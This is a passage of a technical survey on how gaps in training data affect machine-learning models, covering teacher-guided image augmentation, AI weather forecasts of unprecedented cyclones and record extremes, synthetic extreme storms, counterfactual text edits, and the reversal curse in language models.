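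Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, use a second model to decide. Their method, ConfiG, has a small "student" network that trains on the limited dataset and a large "teacher" with much broader training. It adjusts a generated picture x with intended label y to minimise

f(x)² + (1 − t(x))²

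where f(x) is the student's confidence in y and t(x) is the teacher's. The result is low when the teacher recognises the object and the student doesn't. Suppose the intended label is "cow" and the student relies on the background:

| Picture | Student's confidence in "cow" | Teacher's confidence in "cow" | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.905 |
| Camel on sand | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.820 |
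| Cow on sand | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.013 |

The search therefore moves towards cows on sand, without anyone having to name sand as the missing context.

Popp and colleagues tested ConfiG on groups absent from training. In one task, the student had to tell women from men in portraits, but every woman in its training set was young and blond and every man was older and not blond. In another, the training images showed all waterbirds over water and all landbirds over land, with 250 images of each. In a third, the student had to recognise six sports in new places. The student always learned from the teacher's predictions, even when it trained only on real images.

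The table gives worst-group accuracy for portraits and birds, and average accuracy for sports. Diff-Mix is the strongest earlier image-generation method in the comparison. MixUp blends pairs of training images, and the MixUp rows also use flips and stronger crops.

| Training | Portraits | Birds | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 53.4% | 13.0% | 37.7% |
| Real images with MixUp | 74.4% | 37.2% | 61.7% |
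| Diff-Mix | 70.6% | 32.1% | 59.3% |
| ConfiG | 88.2% | 39.5% | 58.7% |
| ConfiG with MixUp | 90.0% | 51.6% | 68.8% |
| The teacher itself | 91.9% | 93.8% | 95.7% |

ConfiG almost closed the gap between the student and its teacher on portraits. This is strong evidence that generated images can make a model robust to contexts missing from its original training data. The necessary knowledge came from outside the student's dataset, because both the teacher and Stable Diffusion had trained on huge web collections.

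ConfiG tripled the worst-group accuracy on birds but left the student far behind the teacher. MixUp, which requires no image generator, did almost as well on birds and slightly better on sports. MixUp's success may also depend on the teacher. If the teacher labels each blended picture, the student can learn some of what the teacher knows, even from crudely altered pictures.

The method depends on a teacher that doesn't share the student's weakness. If the teacher also mistook a cow on sand for a camel, nothing would steer the search towards images of cows on sand. Without a teacher, an edit can change the object being classified. Popp and colleagues show that ActGen, an earlier method guided mainly by the student's errors, could turn a woman's face into a man's while keeping the label "female".

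### Results with newer generators

Image generators have improved quickly, but even the 2025 experiments relied on versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. Popp and colleagues used version 1.4, and Moroianu and colleagues used version 2.1. Results from these older generators are therefore a poor guide to the quality of current ones. A generator that draws the engines of an Airbus A320 correctly would probably narrow the 14-point gap between generated and retrieved aircraft images.

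The data-processing inequality holds however realistic the generated images are, and retrieving real images from the generator's training data remains a necessary comparison wherever researchers have access to that data. Geng and colleagues used early versions of Stable Diffusion because no other modern text-to-image model had public training data at the time.

Generated images still covered unusual styles unevenly in 2026. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, for example, reported smaller gains on quick line drawings. Realistic images can also show combinations that don't belong in a training set. A prompt can put any species in a desert, but even a flawless picture of an animal that never lives there would weaken a useful link between species and habitat.

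## Weather models trained without the strongest storms

Image generators can draw on existing photos and drawings, but weather models have no comparable source of data for hurricanes stronger than any on record. Researchers can imitate this gap by removing known storms from a model's training data and comparing its forecasts of those storms with what happened.

An AI weather model learns from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old measurements with a physics-based model. The usual one is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six hours later:

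x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x(t) contains winds, temperatures and pressures around the globe, and θ is the network's parameters. Training adjusts θ to reduce the errors over decades of such steps. For a five-day forecast, the model runs 20 times, with each output used as the next input. A conventional, or numerical, model instead solves equations for the motion of the air.

A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record, so it lies outside the range of an AI model's training data.

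### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet, a 2022 AI weather model, on five versions of ERA5 for 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa). Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa, and lower pressure means a stronger storm. Within ERA5, a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics roughly marks Category 3 on the hurricane scale, and one below 970 hPa marks Category 5, the highest.

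| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every global snapshot with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, a quarter of the data |
| Random | An equally large share of snapshots, none with a strong cyclone |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | Snapshots with such a pressure in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Snapshots with such a pressure in the tropical North Atlantic |

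They trained five networks on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on the 20 Category 5 storms in ERA5 from 2018 to 2023. They ran each network from 51 slightly different versions of the initial weather.

One of these storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by about 140 km/h in a day in 2023. In almost all forecasts from the full and random versions, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa, although about a day late. In every forecast from the version without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first, then strengthened very slowly and stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. A warning based on these forecasts would have described a Category 3 storm.

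The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the model trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would strengthen for about a day, then much more slowly, with its pressure barely falling below 980 hPa. When forecasts began a day after the storm reached 988 hPa, its pressure was already lower than any tropical value in training, and the model predicted that it would weaken. A few individual forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

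The random version did about as well as the full one, so a smaller training set can't explain the failure. The failure also didn't show up in ordinary test scores. All three versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and the version without strong cyclones predicted the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well as the full version. A cyclone's track depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.

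Tropical training data without strong cyclones fit two rules equally well: storms keep strengthening while conditions allow, or storms stop strengthening near 988 hPa. The network's forecasts came close to the second rule.

The model had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5 without examples in between. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model trained on Category 4 storms would fail on slightly stronger ones, which is closer to what happens with a real gray swan. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same weakness because those models learn in the same way, but they tested only FourCastNet.

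### Why storms in another ocean helped

The versions that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean did much better there than the version that lacked them everywhere. They predicted that all the tested storms would strengthen, and that many would reach a pressure well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as the full version. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because a network could infer the location from its inputs and could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

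Tropical cyclones work the same way in the Atlantic and the Pacific. Heat from condensing water vapour drives them, and the wind is strongest near the low-pressure centre. A network can therefore learn from Atlantic storms how pressure, wind and moisture develop together in a strong Pacific storm.

The training set without strong tropical cyclones still had plenty of storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but they gave the network little evidence about how a hurricane strengthens. These storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and their low pressure often comes with light winds. Weaker tropical cyclones had the right structure but gave no examples of what happens below 988 hPa.

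Both one-ocean versions were still less accurate than the full version. Sun and colleagues suggest that these versions had too few strong storms to learn from. That explanation is plausible for the Pacific, which accounted for about 51% of the strong cyclones removed in the global experiment. It is less convincing for the Atlantic, which accounted for only about 9%. Some of what the network learned may therefore have been specific to each ocean.

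Another possible explanation for the global failure is that the model had not learned the physics of cyclones. Sun and colleagues checked a relation that holds approximately in real cyclones:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V² ÷ r + f × V

Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed around it, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f is a term for the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, neither the full version nor the version trained without strong cyclones satisfied this relation, and the full version was no closer to it overall. Yet the full version forecast the storms far better, so missing examples are a better explanation for the other version's worse forecasts than missing physics.

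### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai. The most rain recorded for that area in the training data of current AI models was 33 mm. Even so, two of these models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, predicted about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead.

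The success seems to contradict the cyclone experiment. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, explain the apparent contradiction by distinguishing two ways to forecast an unprecedented event. In extrapolation, a model infers a stronger event from weaker ones in the same place. In translocation, it applies what it has learned from similar events elsewhere that were at least as strong. Translocation can work for a regional gray swan, which is new to one place, but not for a global one, which is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data.

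Dubai's rainfall was a regional gray swan. It came from a type of winter storm common between 20° and 50° north, and the training data included such storms with up to 126 mm of rain in 12 hours.

To test their explanation, the researchers trained GraphCast further on weather from 2008 to 2017, after capping rain in similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm per 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for the 2024 storm fell to slightly above 30 mm, which should not have happened if it had extrapolated from Dubai's own weather. It still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure, and its accuracy on global weather hardly changed.

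This is strong evidence that storms elsewhere shaped the forecast for Dubai. But besides leaving out heavy rain, the altered data gave GraphCast false examples in which such storms never brought more than 30 mm. Deleting the storms, as in the cyclone experiment, might have done less damage.

Having similar events in the training data does not guarantee a good forecast. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm for five storms that each brought more than 90 mm, although its training data included even heavier rain. One possible reason is that such storms are rare. Another is that training penalizes a forecast twice for putting a sharp band of rain in slightly the wrong place, once where the rain was forecast and once where it fell. This can favour blurred forecasts with lower peaks. Sun and colleagues think this blurring explains much of FuXi's error for Dubai, and acknowledge that it could have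 hidden some ability to extrapolate.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested many more unprecedented events in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond every value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for that grid cell and calendar month. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. Many of these records came from neighbouring cells in the same heatwave or storm.

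GraphCast and FuXi mostly outperformed HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution numerical model, on average weather, but HRES outperformed GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a value broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme local value in training.

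Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that the comparison between the AI models and HRES is unfair. Those AI models each give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 42°C and a 70% chance of 36°C, the best forecast by squared error is 37.8°C. If the old record is 40°C, that forecast is below it, despite the 30% chance of a new record. HRES produces one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 42°C.

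Probabilistic models avoid this problem by producing many possible forecasts, called an ensemble. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's numerical ensemble on heat records in 2022. The Brier score in the table measures the error in the predicted chance of a record. ECMWF's analysis is its best estimate of the actual weather.

| | Numerical ensemble | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
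|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast, by ECMWF's analysis | 39–45% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| The same, by weather stations | 62–63% | 50–52% | 50–52% |
| Improvement in Brier score three days ahead, by ECMWF's analysis | – | 21% | 24% |
| The same, by weather stations | – | 7% | 10% |

The advantage was smaller when forecasts were checked against weather stations, and the numerical ensemble sometimes had the better Brier score when they were checked against ERA5. After a simple statistical correction, the numerical ensemble also missed fewer records (between 9% and 16%), but its Brier score was still worse than those of the AI models.

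These results are good evidence against the claim that AI models are generally worse at forecasting record heat. They are weaker evidence about whether the models can extrapolate, because both studies define records locally. A record in one place may be an ordinary temperature in another, so a model could forecast it using what it learned elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out extrapolation as a weakness.

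In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies. They conclude that numerical models still forecast record-breaking events better than data-driven models do, but describe the evidence as narrow. The formal review excluded preprints, so it doesn't include the results for record heat in 2022.

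### Better forecasts of 178 cyclones

The newer probabilistic models also do well on cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three of them (GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, which underlies WeatherNext 2) on 178 storms of at least hurricane strength.

FGN forecast storm positions better than ECMWF's numerical ensemble for about 90% of the 2025 storms compared, and GenCast did so for 78%. Both also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately. For storms from 2021 to 2023, versions trained only on ERA5 had a smaller lead over the ensemble. GenCast did better on 68% of those storms and FourCastNet 3 on 58%.

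Peak winds in FGN and GenCast were still too weak in 2025, while the numerical ensemble's were closer to ECMWF's analysis. Even so, the two models reproduced much of a cyclone's structure. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the analysis.

Chalumeau and colleagues left all storms in the training data, so their test measures how well the models forecast cyclones when they have trained on similar ones. The gains in position are especially weak evidence about the effect of missing storms, since FourCastNet predicted tracks well even without strong cyclones in its training set. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat numerical models on tracks overall but did poorly on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun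 in 2023.

Better data on real storms may correct the weak winds. ERA5's own cyclone winds are too weak, so a model trained on it learns from those low values. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as on global weather. It forecast intensity better than HAFS, a specialised regional model, even though it used a much coarser grid. The cyclone database improves coverage, but it records only real storms, so it can't supply examples of a storm that has never happened.

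### Turning an ordinary hurricane into an extreme storm

Common remedies for rare events, such as giving them more weight in training, do nothing for an event with no examples, so someone has to create the examples. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a real hurricane and search for a small change in the weather that would have made it much worse.

They used NeuralGCM, which solves equations for the large-scale motion of the air and adds corrections from a neural network trained on ERA5. The model is differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how each number in the starting weather affects the final forecast. Their main example is Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022. They wanted it to turn west and strike the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The method works as follows:

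1. Take the ERA5 weather two days before the target time and run the model forward.
2. Score the result with J = (z − g)² + α_i × (mean squared change to the starting weather) + α_t × (mean squared change during the first hour).
3. Calculate how each starting value affects J, and adjust all the values slightly to lower it.
4. Repeat 1,000 times.

In the formula, z is the height of the 1,000 hPa pressure surface at the target location, which falls as a storm deepens, and g is a very low target for that height. The second term keeps the starting weather close to reality, and the third suppresses unnatural jumps at the start of the forecast.

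The altered Fiona turned west and reached 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa for Sandy. The result depends heavily on α_i, which the user chooses. Making α_i five times larger gave a storm of 940 hPa, and setting it to zero gave 896 hPa. The important changes were mostly outside the hurricane, in a trough of low pressure that merged with it.

Hakim and Agrawal suggest that such storms could serve as synthetic training data. But they warn that the model's grid is too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core. The model's unaltered forecast put Fiona at 985 to 990 hPa for most of the two days, when the real storm was at 930 to 935 hPa.

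### Sampling rare heatwaves

Another approach runs many simulations and concentrates on those that are heading for an extreme. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, applied it to week-long heatwaves in France and the American Midwest. They used PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model, and an AI emulator, a fast imitation of PlaSim trained on 100 simulated years. Their method has four steps:

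1. Start 400 PlaSim simulations in early July.
2. At regular intervals, use the emulator to forecast how hot each simulation is likely to become by the beginning of August.
3. Copy the simulations that are heading for extreme heat, stop some of the others, and let PlaSim continue.
4. Correct for the copying when calculating how often such heat would normally occur.

PlaSim takes little enough compute that the method's estimates can be checked against 50,000 ordinary simulations. The method was accurate for heatwaves that occur once in 50,000 years. Estimates from 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to heatwaves that occur about once in 50 years.

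The emulator could pick out promising simulations, but it was much less reliable on its own and could not replace them. When Lancelin and colleagues used it to generate 50,000 summers directly, it gave the wrong frequency even for heat expected about once a decade.

### When to trust a manufactured extreme

A generator trained only on ordinary weather cannot add reliable information about extreme weather, by the same information argument that applies to generated images. In the heatwave method, the extra information comes from PlaSim's equations. Every heatwave in the final collection is a PlaSim simulation, so the samples are as reliable as PlaSim. A poor emulator would mainly waste computing time by copying the wrong simulations. The study did not test how well PlaSim's rare heatwaves match real ones.

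NeuralGCM's equations still apply in an unusual storm, but its learned corrections may not, because they were trained on past weather. The search could make this problem worse because it looks for any small change that produces an extreme result, and a model error can produce one as easily as real physics can. Image classifiers are similarly vulnerable to tiny changes computed to mislead them.

Hakim and Agrawal ran the same starting weather on a finer version of NeuralGCM, and the storm remained strong, at 929 hPa. The air in the trough was about as cold as the lowest temperatures that weather balloons had recorded nearby at that time of year. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to the manufactured storm, so it is very unlikely, though not impossible. Running the same starting weather in a conventional numerical model would be a more independent check.

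Another problem is that the search method does not give a storm's probability. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* quotes Lin and Emanuel, who introduced the term "gray swan" for cyclones, as saying that a prediction of one is useful only with a statement of its likelihood. Training data need similar information, because a model that trains on too many manufactured hurricanes could start to predict disasters from ordinary storms, much as the classifier trained on 1.4 million simulated deer labeled photographs of other animals as deer. Rare-event sampling supplies the frequencies needed to avoid this.

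An AI model can reproduce extremes well if its training data contain them. In *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator of a global storm-resolving model*, Kwa, Perkins and colleagues (2026) trained an emulator on nine years of a physics simulation with a 3 km grid. Its rainfall and winds closely matched the simulation's up to the most extreme millionth of values, and it used less than a three-hundredth of the computation. The emulator could make simulated extremes much easier to produce, but these results are not evidence that it can go beyond the simulation.

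### An experiment still to be done

No known study has added simulated extremes to a weather model's training set and then measured its forecasts of real ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend this augmentation and say it has already shown promise, because FourCastNet forecasts strong cyclones much better when its training set includes them. But those cyclones came from the ERA5 record, so the comparison shows that coverage helps, not whether simulated storms can provide it. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues still described retraining on simulated extremes as a promising approach for the future.

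Researchers could test this by extending the cyclone experiment. They could add physics-based simulations of Category 3 to 5 storms to the training set that has none, retrain FourCastNet and test it on the same 20 storms. Training another version with an equal amount of simulated ordinary weather instead would show whether any improvement came from the extremes. The hard part, as Sun and colleagues pointed out in 2025, is fitting a simulated storm into a realistic global weather pattern without causing unphysical forecasts.

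## Language models trained on rewritten sentences and one-way facts

Gaps in text are easier to fill than gaps in the weather record because a person or a language model can write the missing sentences, but someone has to know which sentences are missing. A language model can train on thirty versions of a fact and still fail when asked for the same fact in the reverse direction.

### Rewriting a review to flip its label

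Counterfactual augmentation changes an input just enough to reverse its label, whereas most augmentations keep the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit film reviews this way. Each edited review had to express the opposite opinion, remain coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. One editor made a negative review positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8.

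The original and edited versions of a review describe the same film, so they share its genre, actors and plot. Suppose most reviews of horror films in a training set are negative. Once every review has an edited copy with the opposite label, the word "horror" appears equally often with both labels and no longer predicts either. The extra information comes from the editors, who decide which words make a review negative.

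Kaushik and colleagues trained a small LSTM on the original reviews, on the edited ones and on both:

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The pretrained model BERT lost less accuracy on edited reviews. But on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell by more than 30 points when editors rewrote the first sentence. Training on both original and edited pairs greatly improved its accuracy.

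These tests used edits made in the same way as those in the training set, so they don't show how the classifiers would handle new kinds of edits or text from a new source.

### Edits that hide other useful features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that minimal edits can stop a model from learning useful features that the editors did not change. In their example, the first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second sentence, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from the first. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", which makes the second sentence contradict the first.

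Only the verb differs between the two versions, so every other word now appears with both labels. A simple model trained on this pair would use only the verb. It would fail on "The three children near the lady are eating something", where the number makes the sentence false. A model trained on unedited sentences might have learned to use numbers.

Joshi and He make the argument precise with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features follow normal distributions:

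useful features x_r ~ N(y × μ_r, σ_r²)

spurious features x_s ~ N(y × μ_s, σ_s²)

Only the relation between the label y and the spurious features x_s may change in new data. An ideal edit flips the label and moves every useful feature to the average for the new label, but leaves the spurious features unchanged. With unlimited data, a model trained on the original and edited examples gives the spurious features no weight. If the edits change only some of the useful features, the model also gives no weight to the others, because they look as uninformative as the spurious ones.

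For example, take two useful features and one spurious feature. Each averages +1 for one label and −1 for the other, with a variance of 1. Working through the linear model gives these results:

| Training data | Weights (useful, useful, spurious) | Accuracy on data like the original | Accuracy if the spurious feature reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 95.8% | 71.8% |
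| With edits to both useful features | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| With edits to the first useful feature | 1/2, 0, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Joshi and He prove that incomplete edits can be worse than no augmentation if the neglected useful features are more strongly related to the label than the spurious ones. They measure error as the average squared distance between the model's output and the ideal model's output, on data like the original. This measure doesn't capture the benefit in the last column, where even incomplete edits raise accuracy by 12 points. But if the first useful feature carries no information, as with the verb in the sentence about three children, the model in the last row does no better than chance.

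### Testing one kind of edit on another

To see whether real edits have this effect, Joshi and He sorted the edited sentence pairs by the kind of change. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 unedited pairs and 700 pairs with one kind of edit, then tested it on every kind. The baseline model was fine-tuned on 1,400 unedited pairs.

| Training edits | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
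|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on word replacements raised accuracy on word replacements but lowered it on every other kind of rewrite. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on changed negations by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements did less harm, probably because replacing a phrase can change many different features.

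The results were better in a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, where training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five kinds of edit tested. Accuracy on replaced phrases, for instance, rose from 69.0% to 80.8%. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples in this task were edits, compared with half in the first. The many unedited examples may have kept the other useful features informative, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

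Joshi and He then kept the training set at 1,400 sentence pairs but used more kinds of edits. Accuracy on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from other sources, rose as the edits became more varied. This is good evidence that the variety of edits matters separately from their quantity.

Adding more edits of the same kinds helped less. Edited pairs gave better accuracy on MNLI than the same number of unedited pairs only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Edits also helped less when the model had stronger pretraining. They made almost no difference to BERT (60.2% with edits, 59.7% without), and RoBERTa, which had trained on more text, did worse with them (70.1% with edits, 73.8% without).

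In the original data, sentences with words such as "not" were already more likely to be contradictions, and the editors also strengthened this spurious link. On MNLI pairs that contained a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

Allowing larger edits may help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely while reversing their opinion. The resulting text was more varied, and in some settings it improved classifiers more than human-written edits did.

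### Swapping subject and object

Training on a single kind of rewritten sentence can also correct a model's errors on many other kinds of sentences. BERT models trained on MNLI often predicted that "The lawyer saw the actor" implies "The actor saw the lawyer". Shared words are a spurious feature in MNLI, because when all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, the second nearly always follows from the first.

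Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, compared two explanations:

- Under the "Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis", pretraining had not taught BERT the grammar it needed. Repairing the weakness would then take many examples of every construction.
- Under the "Missed Connection Hypothesis", BERT had learned the grammar, but MNLI gave it too little reason to use it. A few examples of one construction could then help with others.

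To create such examples, they swapped the subject and object of existing sentences. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", with the label "does not follow". The program sometimes produced odd sentences or wrong labels. For example, if a buyer met a seller, the seller probably met the buyer too, so "does not follow" would be the wrong label.

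Min and colleagues added up to 1,215 of these pairs to the 297,000 in MNLI. They tested the models on HANS, a separate set of sentence pairs designed to expose this weakness. The table gives accuracy on pairs in which the two sentences share their words but the second does not follow from the first.

| Test sentences | Without augmentation | With 1,215 swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All word-overlap cases | 28% | 73% |
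| With a prepositional phrase, such as "the judge behind the manager" | 41% | 89% |
| With a relative clause, such as "the banker who the tourists saw" | 33% | 83% |

Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples stayed at 84%. On simple swaps of subject and object, accuracy rose to only 53% with 101 added examples, but to 100% with 405. Adding examples with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the models needed examples in which grammar determined the answer.

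The improvement on relative clauses and prepositional phrases supports the Missed Connection Hypothesis, because the added examples were not designed to teach either construction. The results on passive sentences fit the other hypothesis better. Accuracy on these sentences was only 13% even with 1,215 swapped pairs, and adding passive examples instead gave 1%.

Two differences may explain why this narrow augmentation helped while many of Joshi and He's edits did harm. Swapping subject and object trained BERT to use information it had already learned. It also changed less than half a percent of the training set, so nearly all the evidence about other useful features remained.

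### Facts learned in one direction

A language model can also fail to infer what follows from its training text. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could often describe Barrington when given her name, but could not name the film's director.

The training set had three groups of 30 facts. In one group, the name always came first, and in another, the description always came first. Each fact in these two groups appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the models that such facts are reversible.

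The table shows how often the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, gave the exact answer to new questions:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, since a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, the models gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Llama-7B and smaller versions of GPT-3 failed in the same way. Enlarging the dataset from about 3,000 to 40,000 examples didn't help.

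A model such as GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B", but it has trouble when it must recall the fact from training.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when asked about those same parents, it could name the celebrity child in only 33%. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-4's training text stated these facts in one order or both, and the model may have learned to avoid some questions about private individuals.

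### Why paraphrases leave the gap

The models in these experiments learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, from the words before it. Training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1))

where w_t is the word at position t. If every sentence puts Barrington's name first, training raises the probability of the description given the name, p(description | name). A question about the film's director depends on the opposite probability, p(name | description), which the loss never measures for this fact. Thirty paraphrases in the same order repeat the first lesson thirty times. A model that can reverse the fact and one that can't may fit them all equally well.

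The models could have learned a general rule from the facts that appeared in both orders, but they did not. They may have learned a shortcut instead. In a later test with the same kind of data, fine-tuned models always favoured names that had followed descriptions in training, whatever the question. Kempf and colleagues found something similar with CLIP models, which saw sketches of only some classes in training and learned that a sketch never showed the other classes.

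Different wordings still help a model answer questions that run in the same direction as the training sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote six-sentence biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a language model from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half the people and tested it on the other half.

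| Biographies of each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five different wordings in the fixed order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

The model had memorised the single biographies almost perfectly, yet could not answer most questions about them. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state as it processed a biography. When the model had been trained on a single fixed-order biography per person, the classifiers could not read the employer until just before the text named it. When it had been trained on five varied biographies per person, they could read all six facts immediately after the person's name.

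When the facts in a biography always come in the same order, the model can predict an employer from the birth date and university that come before it. In a shuffled biography, the employer sometimes comes first, so the model can predict it only from the name. Shuffling thus works like an augmentation targeted at misleading context, which here is the preceding facts. Varying the biographies of some people also made facts about others easier to retrieve, even those with only one biography.

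But all these biographies begin with a name. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li asked their models to name the person who matched a set of facts. Accuracy was close to 0% for every training method and model size they tried, unless the training text gave the facts before the name.

### Training on reversed text

If the order of the words causes the problem, changing the order should help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text together with reversed copies of it. They compared several ways to reverse a sentence:

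- Word by word, "Daphne Barrington directed the film" becomes "film the directed Barrington Daphne".
- With names kept whole, it becomes "film the directed Daphne Barrington".
- With random segments kept whole, it might become "the film / directed / Daphne Barrington".

The reversed text is ungrammatical, but it makes the model predict the name after the description. The table shows results for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on sentences about invented celebrities. In both columns, the question reverses the order of the training sentence.

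| Fine-tuning text | Naming the person | Giving the description |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| With reversed copies, names kept whole | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| With reversed copies, random segments kept whole | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Accuracy in the original direction changed by only a few points. Reversing word by word hardly helped, because it trained the model to produce "Barrington Daphne" when the correct answer was "Daphne Barrington". Keeping names whole fixed this for names but not for descriptions, which are longer. The reversed text has to contain the answer in the form the question requires.

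An experiment with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies shows how specific the learning can be. Models trained with word-by-word reversal could give 99.3% of last names but no full names. When the reversal kept names whole, models could give 99.0% of full names but only 0.3% of last names on their own. Neither method enabled models to identify a person from a birth date alone. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other facts, so the model never has to predict it from just one of them.

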